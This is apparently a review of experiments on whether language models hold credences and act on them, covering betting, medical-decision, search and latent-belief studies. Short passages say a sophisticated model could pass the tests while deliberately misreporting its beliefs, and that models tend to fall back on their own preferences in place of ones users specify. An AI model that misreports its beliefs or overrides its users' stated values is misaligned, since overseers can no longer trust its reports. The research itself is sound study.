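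Examples of flips had much more effect than stating the coin's bias. As few as three examples brought the probabilities noticeably closer to the bias, though even 100 did not bring them all the way. This is the opposite of what the Principal Principle requires, since past flips should make no difference once the chance is known.

Gupta and colleagues tested how the models used the flips by showing them 50 from a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads, followed by 50 with a 0.25 chance. The researchers described each model's behaviour with a discount factor γ. Each flip multiplies the heads count and the tails count by γ, then adds 1 to the count for its outcome. The probability of heads is the heads count divided by the sum of the two counts. Old flips count as much as new ones when γ is 1. When γ is lower, old flips count for less, and the latest flip eventually has a weight of 1 − γ.

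The best fit was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for the version trained to follow instructions, so the latest flip had weights of about 12 and 53 per cent. Some forgetting is sensible if the coin may have changed. But in the instruction-trained version the latest flip outweighs all the earlier ones together, which makes it hard to accept the researchers' view that the models' errors come mainly from poor starting points and not from faulty updating. The researchers claim only that language models' predictions can behave in a Bayesian way, not that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

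*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's Stated Answer with its Revealed Belief. The Stated Answer is its answer to a multiple-choice question about the chance, and the Revealed Belief is the set of probabilities it gives to possible endings of a sentence, such as "The die lands on face". For a single fair die, many of the open-weight models tested chose the right probability nearly every time, but the same models usually favoured face 1 when they completed the sentence. With two options described as equally likely, Llama 3 70B strongly preferred "Left" to "Right".

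"Revealed Belief" is a misleading name if the model is only telling a story. A model trained on human text will learn which numbers people like to write, and its preference for 1 may reflect this. The name fits better where the researchers changed the information in the prompt, because a fixed preference for certain numbers can't explain a change in the model's output.

In one set of prompts, the text described an earlier roll and said it had no bearing on the next. The models' probabilities for the next roll should have stayed the same, but they moved towards or away from the earlier result. For each of 11 base models, the researchers report the largest error on any face, averaged over dice with different numbers of faces. Averaged across the models, this error was about 0.11 with no earlier roll and 0.21 with one, and it grew for every model.

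In other prompts, the text gave partial information about the result, for example that it was even. This is inadmissible evidence in Lewis's sense, so it should override the known chance. The models did better at completing the sentence than at answering the question. When the text said that the result was even and greater than two, 10 of 11 models almost always chose the wrong probability from the options. But when completing the sentence, 8 of the 11 gave every face a probability within 0.12 of the correct one. The models' response to the information therefore did not depend on being able to answer the question. It may have depended only on knowing that "even" and "three" don't go together.

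### A full test of the Principal Principle

Mondal and colleagues come closest to testing the whole principle. They vary the chance, the irrelevant history and the news of the result, but they never offer a bet. None of the other experiments described here combines all four steps either, though a test that did would be easy to build.

In a hypothetical experiment, a machine draws a ball at random from a drum of 100, shows its colour and puts it back. The experimenter tells the model how many balls are blue, then gives it more information. The right-hand column below gives the smallest win that would make a bet on blue worth considering if the possible loss is 1 unit.

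| What the model learns | Credence that this ball is blue | Smallest win |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of the 100 balls are blue | 0.30 | 2.33 |
| 30 are blue, and the last three draws were blue | 0.30 | 2.33 |
| Either 30 or 70 are blue, with equal probability, and the last three draws were blue | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 30 are blue, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that this ball is blue | 0.63 | 0.58 |
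| 30 are blue, and the same witness says that the previous ball was blue | 0.30 | 2.33 |

The third row checks whether the model uses the past draws. Without it, a model that ignored all past draws would seem to follow the principle. Three blue draws are about 12.7 times as probable from a drum with 70 blue balls as from one with 30, so they should strongly affect the model's answer when the contents are unknown. The last two rows use nearly the same words, so a model that becomes more confident of blue whenever a witness mentions it will fail the fifth row.

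The experimenter should ask for the probability and offer each bet in separate copies of the same conversation. In another copy, the experimenter should ask how many balls are blue, to check that the model still accepts the figure of 30 after three blue draws. Repeating the test with other numbers of blue balls would show whether the credence follows the chance or just happens to be near 0.30.

The design partly avoids the problem of unknown desires, because it relies on comparisons between rows. A constant aversion to betting would raise every figure in the right-hand column, but the first, second and fifth would still be equal, and the other two would still be lower. Letting the model choose between a ticket on blue and a ticket in a lottery with a known chance of winning can be a useful addition, but it can't replace bets at different odds. A model that treated every stated chance of 0.30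 as if it were 0.40 would be indifferent between the ticket on blue and a 30 per cent lottery, just as if it followed the principle.

### Would passing show a credence?

Urn problems are common in textbooks, so a model could recognise the kind of problem, apply the standard method and give the right answer in every row, including the bets. The reasoning models that solved ProteinWorld did much the same when they wrote out Bayes' theorem and filled in the numbers.

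A model may have a credence even if it calculates its answer. An actuary may work out on paper that a bridge has a 2 per cent chance of flooding, and become 2 per cent confident that it will flood. This is her credence, and not just the solution to an exercise, because she relies on it afterwards, for example when she sets the premium or decides whether to drive home that way.

The drum, by contrast, is imaginary. There is no ball for the model to be confident about, so at best the test measures how confident it thinks someone in that situation should be. A stronger version would use a real random event that affects the model's task. Suppose a coding agent has to run a program whose code plainly shows that it fails at random 30 per cent of the time and destroys a file when it does. The agent can make a backup first, but this takes time. The log of earlier runs contains irrelevant history.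 In some trials, the program settles in advance whether the run will fail, and a monitoring tool that is right 80 per cent of the time reports the result. The instructions never mention probabilities or ask for one.

Suppose the agent makes a backup when the program fails 30 per cent of the time but not when it fails 1 per cent of the time. Suppose a streak of successes in the log makes no difference, but a reliable report that the next run will succeed leads the agent to skip the backup. Skill at exam questions would explain this only if the agent also used that skill, unprompted, to decide what to do, and on Lewis's definition that is a large part of having a credence. If an agent could solve the drum problem but ignored the failure rate when deciding whether to make a backup, we should conclude that it can calculate with chances but doesn't use those calculations to guide its actions.

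## Experiments that compare stated probabilities with choices and bets

Researchers can test whether a model acts on the probabilities it states by asking one copy for a probability and another for a decision. Because decisions also depend on values, some researchers tell the model what every outcome is worth. Yamin and colleagues instead look for patterns in the model's answers that no set of values could explain.

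### Testing a report without knowing the model's values

In one set of experiments, researchers give a model a short description of a patient, such as a man in his fifties or sixties whose electrocardiogram shows a slow electrical signal in the heart. In one context window, they ask for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. In another, they ask whether the model can make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. They then classify the second reply as one of three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

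The conditions are structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart disease and diabetes cases come from real records, and the fever and colic cases come from probabilistic models built by an expert in children's medicine. Each set has 200 cases, and the researchers ran every case five times. They tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout.

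Yamin and colleagues don't require a believer to make the best choice every time. On their definition, an agent with credence p gives its actions whatever probabilities qₐ maximise

Σₐ qₐ × EUₐ(p) − C(q)

Here EUₐ(p) is the expected utility of action a, and C is a penalty that can make the agent spread its choices over several actions. One common choice of C gives the softmax formula, which also converts logits into token probabilities. With this choice, an agent that can only diagnose or rule out will diagnose 73 per cent of the time if the expected utility of diagnosing is 1 unit higher. Other choices of C describe an agent that is reluctant to depart from a default policy, or one that prepares for the worst of several possible utility functions. The utilities can be almost anything, as long as they depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill.

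If such an agent states its true credence, its behaviour has to pass two tests. The sufficiency test checks whether the stated probability captures everything the agent knows about the patient's condition that affects its decision. With θ for the patient's true condition, this means that

Pr(a | θ, p) = Pr(a | p)

So among patients with the same stated probability, the agent should diagnose the ill and the healthy at the same rate.

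Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 0.5 probability of being ill, and 100 of them turn out to be ill. For simplicity, suppose also that the model can't defer.

| | Model diagnoses the disease | Model rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 70 | 30 |
| Healthy | 30 | 70 |

If 0.5 were the model's credence for all 200, it would have no basis for treating the ill patients differently from the healthy ones. Giving more weight to missed diseases could lead it to diagnose 90 per cent of both groups, and giving more weight to false alarms could lead it to diagnose 10 per cent of both, but no such weighting could produce rates of 70 per cent for the ill and 30 per cent for the healthy. Some sign of illness in the descriptions must have affected the model's decisions but not the probabilities it stated. An outsider can therefore predict illness better from the decisions than from the stated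 probabilities. Giving every patient a probability of 0.5 produces an average squared error of 0.25, while giving 0.7 to those the model diagnosed and 0.3 to the rest reduces the error to 0.21.

A model can fail this test even if it has a credence and tries to report it. If its credence is 0.4 in some cases and 0.6 in others, but it rounds both to 0.5, its decisions will contain information that its reports leave out. Random variation in the reports has the same effect. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same request, the standard deviation of the stated probabilities averaged about 0.10.

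The monotonicity test checks whether the stated probability guides action. With only two actions, the model should diagnose the disease more often, or at least no less often, as its stated probability rises. With three, researchers also need to know where deferring fits in. Let dₐ be the value of action a if the patient is ill minus its value if the patient is healthy. The test requires that

M(p) = Σₐ qₐ(p) × dₐ

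never falls as p rises. Suppose dₐ is 1 for diagnosing, 0.4 for deferring and 0 for ruling out. A model that diagnoses 10 per cent of patients at a stated probability of 0.2, and defers on 30 per cent, has an M of 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.22. If it diagnoses 50 per cent and defers on 40 per cent at a stated probability of 0.6, M rises to 0.66.

The researchers don't know dₐ, so they sort the cases into five groups by stated probability. They then search for the values of dₐ, between 0 and 1, that maximize the smallest rise in M from one group to the next. They call this maximum γ. If γ is negative, no values make the choices monotone. The search is very permissive because it allows values that reverse the order of the actions. A model that diagnosed the disease less often as its stated probability of the disease rose could pass, because the search could treat it as an agent that prefers wrong diagnoses.

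### Results of the medical tests

Yamin and colleagues measured failures of sufficiency in two ways. The first was conditional mutual information, which is how much the action reveals about the outcome once the stated probability is known. It was above zero for all 16 combinations of model and task, so by this measure the stated probabilities always left out some information that the actions revealed. The second was the percentage by which knowing the action reduced the squared error of a prediction, as in the invented case.

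| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Crying | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | about 30 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

By this second measure, the improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. This measure is more cautious because the researchers tested each prediction on patients none of whose repetitions had been used to fit it. They conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That describes the averages fairly, but not the results for heart disease, where DeepSeek's decisions revealed more than those of the model in the invented case.

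Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. Yamin and colleagues adjusted the stated probabilities to match the true frequencies as closely as possible without changing the probabilities' order, but the mutual information stayed above zero in every combination.

Choices were more often monotone. γ was clearly positive in 9 of the 16 combinations, and in 6 others the uncertainty range included zero but no negative values. Only Llama on fever clearly failed, with a γ of −0.011. The same model can also pass one test and fail the other. On crying, Llama had both the highest γ (0.27) and the highest mutual information (0.42). Its stated probability predicted its decisions well, but the decisions still contained a lot of information that the probability left out.

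A third check tested whether the stated probability stays the same when the request changes. The researchers told each model that they would score its answer by squared error, a rule that rewards honesty, and compared the result with its usual answer for the same patient. The typical difference was no more than about 0.11 for both settings of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek, which is similar to the variation between repetitions of a single prompt. For Llama it was 0.22, more than twice that variation. Being told that honesty will be rewarded shouldn't change an honest answer, so at least one of Llama's two numbers is a poor guide to any credence it has.

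The last check applies the law of iterated expectation, the rule behind the martingale test, that learning a further fact should leave a credence unchanged on average:

P(θ | x) = Σⱼ P(θ | x, zⱼ) × P(zⱼ | x)

Here x is the description of the patient and the zⱼ are the possible answers to another question. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 that a patient's electrocardiogram is abnormal, and a probability of heart disease of 0.6 if it is abnormal and 0.2 if it is normal. Without knowing the result, the model should give a probability of heart disease of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. The models' errors on this check were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently the best. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here, so making choices that fit one's stated probabilities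 is a different skill from stating coherent probabilities.

### Why passing would not prove belief

Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and monotonicity are all that such an experiment can test if researchers see only a model's reports and choices and know nothing about its utilities. The data pass both tests if and only if some possible agent of the kind they define (with a slightly looser condition on C) has the stated probabilities as its credences and produces exactly the same data.

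Both tests are needed because a program that states random numbers and chooses random diagnoses passes the sufficiency test, since its choices reveal nothing about the patients. Even a system that passes both tests has been shown to behave like a believer only in the cases the researchers tried. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is like failing to refute the report, and that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

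A system could also pass these tests without having a single state that produces both its reports and its choices. For example, it might use one copy of a medical table to write probabilities and an identical copy to choose diagnoses. To rule this out, researchers have to change something inside the system and see whether the report and the choice change together.

### Bets, searches and challenges

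Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, take the other approach and tell models what to value. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. In their betting experiment, a model has 100 dollars to bet on the answer to a yes-or-no question, at odds set by a prediction market. The prompt instructs it to maximise either the money itself or the logarithm of the money. In the second case, someone whose credence p is above the market's probability m should bet a fraction

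(p − m) / (1 − m)

of her money on "yes". For a fair coin that the market gives a 25 per cent chance of heads, this is a third of her money. Someone who cares only about the amount of money should bet all of it whenever p and m differ.

The researchers first used a fair coin to check that the models understood the task. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the right amount every time. Only Gemma 2 9B ever bet on the wrong side. The full coin prompt includes a worked example with the wrong recommended bet, $13.30 instead of the $40 given by the formula, but the better models still got the answer right.

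The main experiment used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. The models' bets were often inconsistent with their own stated probabilities. Under the logarithmic instruction, most models would have come closer, on average, to the bets their probabilities called for by betting nothing. Every model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side in most cases. Each model nevertheless bet in similar directions under the two instructions, with a correlation of about 0.9.

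Some of these mismatches may be less serious than they look. Suppose the market's probability is 0.454, and a model states 0.47 when asked directly but estimates 0.44 when betting. If it maximizes expected winnings, it should bet 100 dollars on "yes" at 0.47 and 100 dollars on "no" at 0.44, the largest mismatch possible. Under the logarithmic instruction, it should bet only about 3 dollars in either case. Small shifts in estimates near the market's probability can therefore explain many bets on the wrong side, but not the poor results for the size of the logarithmic bets.

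The betting prompt also shows the market's probability, which the direct question does not. A sensible forecaster who started at 0.70 might move to 0.55 after seeing a market at 0.45, and she should then bet less. But any average of the two probabilities is still on the same side of the market as her own, so deferring to the market would not make her switch from "yes" to "no".

In the second experiment, Pal and colleagues gave models 400 trivia questions and the option of calling a search tool that, according to the prompt, always returned the right answer. They sorted the questions into ten groups by the model's confidence and used a rank correlation to check whether it searched less often as confidence rose. This method doesn't assume any particular level of confidence at which a model ought to search. The correlation is +1 if the search rate falls with every step up in confidence, 0 if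 there is no relationship, and −1 if the rate rises with every step. Most correlations were positive but well below 1. They were close to 0 for Mistral Small with stated probabilities and for Llama with token probabilities.

The third experiment challenged the model's answers with replies such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". A model with credences should change its answer more readily when it is less sure of it. With confidence measured by token probability, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 on the same scale across four sets of questions, and GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than either, scored only 0.44.

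The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. On one set of short factual questions, Llama scored 0.64 when confidence meant how often it repeated its answer, and −0.89 when it meant the token probability of "T" after a question about whether the answer was true. Both scores were calculated from the same decisions by Llama to stick with its answer or give way. Anyone who used only the first score would conclude that Llama's confidence guided its decisions quite well, while using only the second would lead to nearly the opposite conclusion.

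Good calibration did not predict consistent action. Across the experiments, the average correlation between a model's calibration and its consistency was 0.17, compared with 0.51 for accuracy and consistency. Neither figure is precise, because the experiments covered only seven models, or three when consistency was measured against how often a model repeated an answer. Asking the three open-weight models to end their answers with a percentage helped more, raising their consistency under challenge by 0.19 on the repeated-answer measure. A number already in the conversation may give a model something to act on that it would not otherwise have used.

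### Separating poor estimates from poor choices

A model can lose a bet because it misjudged the probability or because it chose badly given its judgment. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure these errors separately. They show a model a table of past cases and ask for the probability that a new case is positive. In a separate prompt, they state the penalties for a false positive and a false negative and ask the model to choose a label. They construct the tables, so they know the right probability and the best choice.

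Suppose the right probability is 0.35, a false positive costs 3 and a false negative costs 7. Calling the case positive has an expected cost of 0.65 × 3 = 1.95, and calling it negative has an expected cost of 0.35 × 7 = 2.45. The best choice is "positive", and it would be for any probability above 0.3. Now suppose the model states 0.25, which would make "negative" the better choice. Acting on its stated probability would cost it an extra 0.50, which Sun and colleagues call belief loss. The rest of its loss is the optimisation residual, the cost of the choice it really made minus the cost of the choice its stated probability recommends:

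total loss = belief loss + optimisation residual

If the model calls the case negative, the residual is 0 and its total loss is 0.50. If it calls the case positive, the residual is −0.50 and its total loss is 0. A negative residual means the model chose better than it would have by acting on its own report, which is the pattern the sufficiency test is designed to detect.

When the tables were simple, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no costly errors at any of nine cost settings, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning. As the tables became more complicated, such models' losses came mainly from errors in their probabilities. GPT-5.5 without reasoning did worse even on the simple tables, mainly because of its choices. To find out why, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities, so that it only had to choose. It reliably chose the best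 action with medium reasoning, but only 87 to 90 per cent of the time without reasoning.

Training can also improve a model's stated probabilities much more than its decisions, or the reverse. Sun and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on three tasks involving invented data, weather forecasting and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate probabilities greatly improved the probabilities, but improved the decisions much less when the model made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions and barely changed the probabilities. If both outputs came from one state, improving that state should have improved both, so in this model they seem to depend at least partly on different processes. When the model's stated probability was included in the conversation where it chose, training on probabilities did reduce its losses on all three tasks.

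The distinction matters for interpreting *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026), which studies a chess variant where each player can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece. On every turn, the model chooses a move and states how likely each of several enemy pieces is to hold the role. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces to which it had given a probability of at least 0.5, but only one held the role. The other four model settings did better on small samples, from 2 out of 14 for GPT-5 mini to 4 out of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

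This shows severe overconfidence, but an overconfident player can still act on what she believes. Another of Joshi's results is more relevant to whether Flash-Lite did. In 91 captures where it had named at least two suspects, the piece it took was one of them only 26 per cent of the time, about what one would expect if its suspicions had no influence on its captures. But a player can also capture a piece for tactical reasons, and the model had to name only its leading suspects. In one game, it won by capturing the right piece for tactical reasons, after giving that piece no probability. So winning was no evidence that the model's beliefs were accurate, and a capture was often no evidence that it had any belief about where the role was.

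### Explaining a mismatch

Suppose a model states a probability of 0.8 that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but refuses a bet that wins 1 unit if he did and loses 1 if he did not. On the betting interpretation, the model's credence is whatever its bets imply, so the mismatch needs no explanation, but Lewis's definition allows at least six possible explanations, which predict different results in further tests.

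| Explanation | What further tests should show |
|---|---|
| The model has no credence | No single probability fits its choices at different odds, whatever it values |
| It misreports its credence | One probability fits its choices, but not the one it states |
| It has unusual preferences | The stated probability fits its choices once researchers work out its preferences |
| It is averse to risk | It refuses or reduces bets on both sides, but doesn't prefer the side it thinks is a bad bet |
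| It fails to follow the payoffs | It chooses badly even when the prompt supplies the probability |
| It treats the bet as fiction | The mismatch shrinks when the choice affects a task it is really carrying out |

Aversion to risk explains the refused bet on Fincher well, but few of the experimental results. It can't explain a failure of the sufficiency test. Yamin and colleagues prove that the condition still holds for agents with the attitudes to risk that Kahneman and Tversky described, because such an agent still faces the same gamble with any two patients for whom it has the same credence. Risk aversion also can't explain why the models that Pal and colleagues tested bet against their own probabilities, since a cautious bettor would bet little or nothing rather than back the side she expects to lose. In other experiments, models seem not to be cautious enough. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful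 to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often state their uncertainty accurately but act as if errors carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties are severe.

Other unusual preferences are harder to rule out. Another 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues, cited by Sun and colleagues, found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies. If so, comparing a model's bets with the best bets under the researcher's instructions may measure obedience as much as belief. The sufficiency test avoids this problem, but only by assuming that the model's values don't depend on the patient's description. Suppose developers have trained a model to be especially careful with elderly patients, and its stated probabilities don't take enough account of age. Among patients given the same stated probability, a larger share of the elderly would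 be ill, and the model would diagnose a larger share of them. Under the sufficiency test, this would count as unreported knowledge, even though it may be only a policy towards old people. Yamin and colleagues accept that nothing in the data could distinguish the two, and count anything that predicts the patient's condition as part of the belief. They need some such rule, because if values could depend on the description, any pattern of choices would make sense, even for an agent with no beliefs about the patient.

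Models clearly do sometimes fail to follow the payoffs. This is the best explanation of why GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose badly in more than a tenth of cases when it could see the probability. It doesn't explain GPT-4o's bets on the wrong side well, because GPT-4o had bet perfectly on the coin. Evidence on how well current models use payoffs in general is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models a series of work contracts and asked how confident they were of success and whether they would accept. It found that all of them were approximately rational decision makers, and that their profits depended mainly on how well calibrated they were. Differences in format may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. A model that has just stated its confidence can calculate from that number, as Qwen3-8B did when it could see its own report, whereas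 a model that starts a new conversation has to estimate the probability again.

It is reasonable to suspect that models treat bets as fiction, since Pal and colleagues told them that no real money was changing hands. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models bet in an invented currency, LLMCoin, and acknowledges that the researchers did very little to convince the models that it mattered. A model that took neither the money nor the task seriously might bet on anything, though not necessarily at random, so the correlation of 0.9 between the two instructions doesn't rule out this explanation. The search experiment is better evidence against it, because assistants call search tools in their ordinary work. The mismatch there was milder but didn't disappear, so treating bets as fiction may explain part of the mismatch in the betting experiments. Nobody has yet run the cleanest comparison,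 in which the same model faces the same uncertainty in an imaginary bet and in a task whose result depends on its choice.

Misreporting has the most direct support. When a model's decisions predict the outcome better than its stated probability does, the decisions must use information that the report leaves out. Misreporting in this sense could be due to rounding, random variation, or training that taught the model to write certain percentages, and needn't involve any intention to deceive. The stated number may also measure something other than the probability of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered a question and reported their confidence, then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The reports were more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. A number like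 that could be a poor measure of credence even if it guided action very well.

A model's actions can also respond to things that should not affect its credence. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models to predict the direction of a market in cases where prediction was provably impossible. The models committed to an answer 6.5 per cent of the time when they saw only the question, and 54 per cent when they saw the most elaborate display of market data. In a separate comparison, a display of invented figures raised commitment from 24.5 to 36.8 per cent, almost the same as the 37.6 per cent for real data. Aggarwal argues that the models fail at deciding whether to act at all. A model might also take a page of data as a sign that the user wants a prediction, and provide one without becoming more confident in it. Asking for a probability in a copy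 of each conversation would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Comparing one stated probability with one choice can't show whether a model lacks a credence, because a model that has one but misreports it could produce the same mismatch. Pal and colleagues think that missing credences and misreporting probably both contribute. They suggest that the usual measurements may all fail to capture the confidence a model acts on, but also that a model may have no fixed confidence to capture. GPT-5's results are evidence against the second suggestion for that model, since its decisions added little information beyond its stated probabilities on three of the four medical tasks. Llama 4 Scout's results are less clear evidence against it, because the model's stated probabilities changed with the wording of the request and left out much of what its decisions revealed. For either model, the more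 direct test is whether a single number, stated or not, can predict its decisions across many different odds, which is the approach Smolin and Wilder take.

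## Predicting a model's answers from one inferred degree of belief

Suppose a model says that an event is 60 per cent likely, then turns down a bet that wins 2 units if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Smolin and Wilder point out that people contradict themselves in similar ways, because they turn vague opinions into exact numbers or choices imperfectly. Smolin and Wilder therefore treat each of a model's answers as a noisy sign of a degree of belief that nobody can observe directly. If a model acts as though it has such a degree of belief about a case, one number should be enough to predict all its answers about that case reasonably well, which would be impossible if its answers to different questions were unrelated.

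### Sixteen questions about each case

They tested nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains.

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a profile from a US health survey, such as that of a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this game, players with hidden roles try to work out who among them is a werewolf. The model reads part of a game as one player would have seen it, and the unknown is whether another player is a werewolf.
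- **Scientific forecasting.** The model reads the materials from two versions of a survey experiment. In one example, some participants read that the stock market was rising and others read about a telephone company, and then everyone rated how blue-collar workers had fared. The unknown is which group gave the higher average rating.

Three of the 16 questions ask the model how probable the event is. One asks for a number between 0 and 1, one for a choice among five ranges, and one for a phrase between "Very unlikely" and "Very likely". The other 13 ask for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate the player. One of these leaves the model to judge how probable the event must be to justify a yes. The other 12 set that probability using a threshold, a bet or a statement of how bad each error would be, with four levels of each. Every prompt contains the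 full case description and asks the model to reason before answering.

The researchers kept only the cases where they could read all 16 answers. For seven models, that was at least 95 per cent of the cases in every domain, but for Llama 3.1 70B it was only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases. If Llama's unreadable answers came mostly from cases it handled poorly, excluding those cases inflated its results.

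### The statistical model

Smolin and Wilder call the unobserved number z and assume that the probability a model states is a random draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

These draws have mean z and vary less around it when φ is larger. If z is 0.3 and φ is 20, the stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1.

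Each decision has a logistic curve:

ln [P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β × ln [z / (1 − z)], with β > 0

The values of α and β can differ between decisions. Together they determine the threshold, which is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. β also determines how sharply the model switches between the two answers as z changes. Suppose the threshold is 1/3 and z is 0.5, so the odds given by z are twice those at the threshold. The model then says yes 67 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 99.9 per cent of the time if β is 10.

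Because β must be positive, a higher z always makes the model more likely to act as though the event will happen. Without some restriction of this kind, a single number could reproduce any behaviour. For example, the first 13 binary digits of z could record the 13 decisions, with a 1 meaning that the model answers yes. In a blog post, Wilder adds that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. If a model accepted a bet on kidney disease only when z was between 0.3 and 0.5, an observer might predict its bets very well, but z would not be its confidence that the patient was ill.

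Smolin and Wilder also assume that the answers vary independently once z is fixed, so any connection between answers must come from z. They fit the curves on one set of cases. For each new case, they infer z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

Suppose, for example, that z can only be 0.2 or 0.6, which are equally common, and that β is 2 for two decisions with thresholds of 1/3 and 0.2. The model says yes to the first decision with probability 0.2 if z is 0.2, and with probability 0.9 if z is 0.6. If it says yes, the odds that z is 0.6 are 0.9 to 0.2, which is a probability of 0.82. It says yes to the second decision with probability 0.5 if z is 0.2 and 0.97 if z is 0.6, so the predicted probability of a yes to the second decision is 0.82 × 0.97 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.89. If the model had said no to the first decision, the prediction would have been 0.55.

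### How well one number predicts

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder predicted all 13 decisions from the answers to the three probability questions, and then predicted those answers from the decisions. They measured success partly by the concordance index. For each decision, this index looks at every pair of cases in which the model said yes to one and no to the other, and gives the share of pairs in which the prediction was higher for the yes case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their tendency to say yes rose only loosely with z, while the strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a sharp threshold.

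Adding a second hidden number per case did not improve the predictions, and neither did using more flexible curves. A second number could have captured something else that varied from case to case, such as how frail a patient seemed, if the models' choices had also depended on it.

The main test still allowed the observer to study examples of each kind of decision beforehand. For a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all the decisions and put the threshold implied by the instructions, τ, into the equation:

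ln [P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β × (ln [z / (1 − z)] − ln [τ / (1 − τ)])

They could then fit the equation without any bets and predict a model's bets from z and the odds alone. They also fitted it on two domains to predict the third, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the ordering was still almost perfect, and the predictions explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy was well below that of the main test. This is the best evidence in the study that z works like a degree of belief, because the equation describes an agent that compares its confidence with whatever threshold the payoffs imply.

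An observer usually has only one stated probability, not 15 other answers. Smolin and Wilder measured how much this loses by comparing predictions from the stated probability alone with predictions from all the other answers, counting only the part of each score above 0.5. For example, if the stated probability scored 0.87 and the other answers together scored 0.90, the share recovered would be 0.37/0.40, or about 92 per cent. The share was above 90 per cent for the best models and lower for weak ones. So a strong model's stated probability contains most of the information needed to predict how it will order cases, at least on questions like these.

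### The same decision in three wordings

The threshold, betting and cost prompts come in matched sets. Here is one set for a patient who has kidney disease with probability p.

| Wording | What the prompt specifies | When to say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3 per cent | p ≥ 0.333 |
| Bet | Win 2 points if the patient is ill, lose 1 if not | 2p > 1 − p |
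| Costs | Missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test | 2p > 1 − p |

If p is 0.4, the bet gains 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. Screening has an expected loss of 0.6 and not screening 0.8, so screening is also better by 0.2. If p is 0.3, the bet loses 0.1 points on average and screening is worse by 0.1. Someone who cares only about the stated payoffs should therefore give the same answer to all three prompts. The other sets use thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

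The fitted curves show the threshold at which each model switched. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three wordings. Qwen3 32B's and Gemma 3 4B's were further off and depended on the wording. Models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action. This might be risk aversion, so Smolin and Wilder do not call it irrational.

A model with misplaced thresholds can still be consistent about which cases are more likely. For example, a weak model might switch answers at 0.25 when the prompt gives a threshold, at 0.40 when it gives costs, and at 0.60 when it offers a bet.

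| Patient's z | Threshold prompt | Cost prompt | Bet | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | No | No | No | No |
| 0.30 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 0.45 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.70 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This model contradicts itself about two of the four patients. But within each column, it never says yes to one patient and no to another with a higher z. If it accepts the bet on a patient, someone who knows how it usually answers can predict that it will also screen that patient in the other two wordings. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe even their less capable models as having degrees of belief, though these may not be probabilities.

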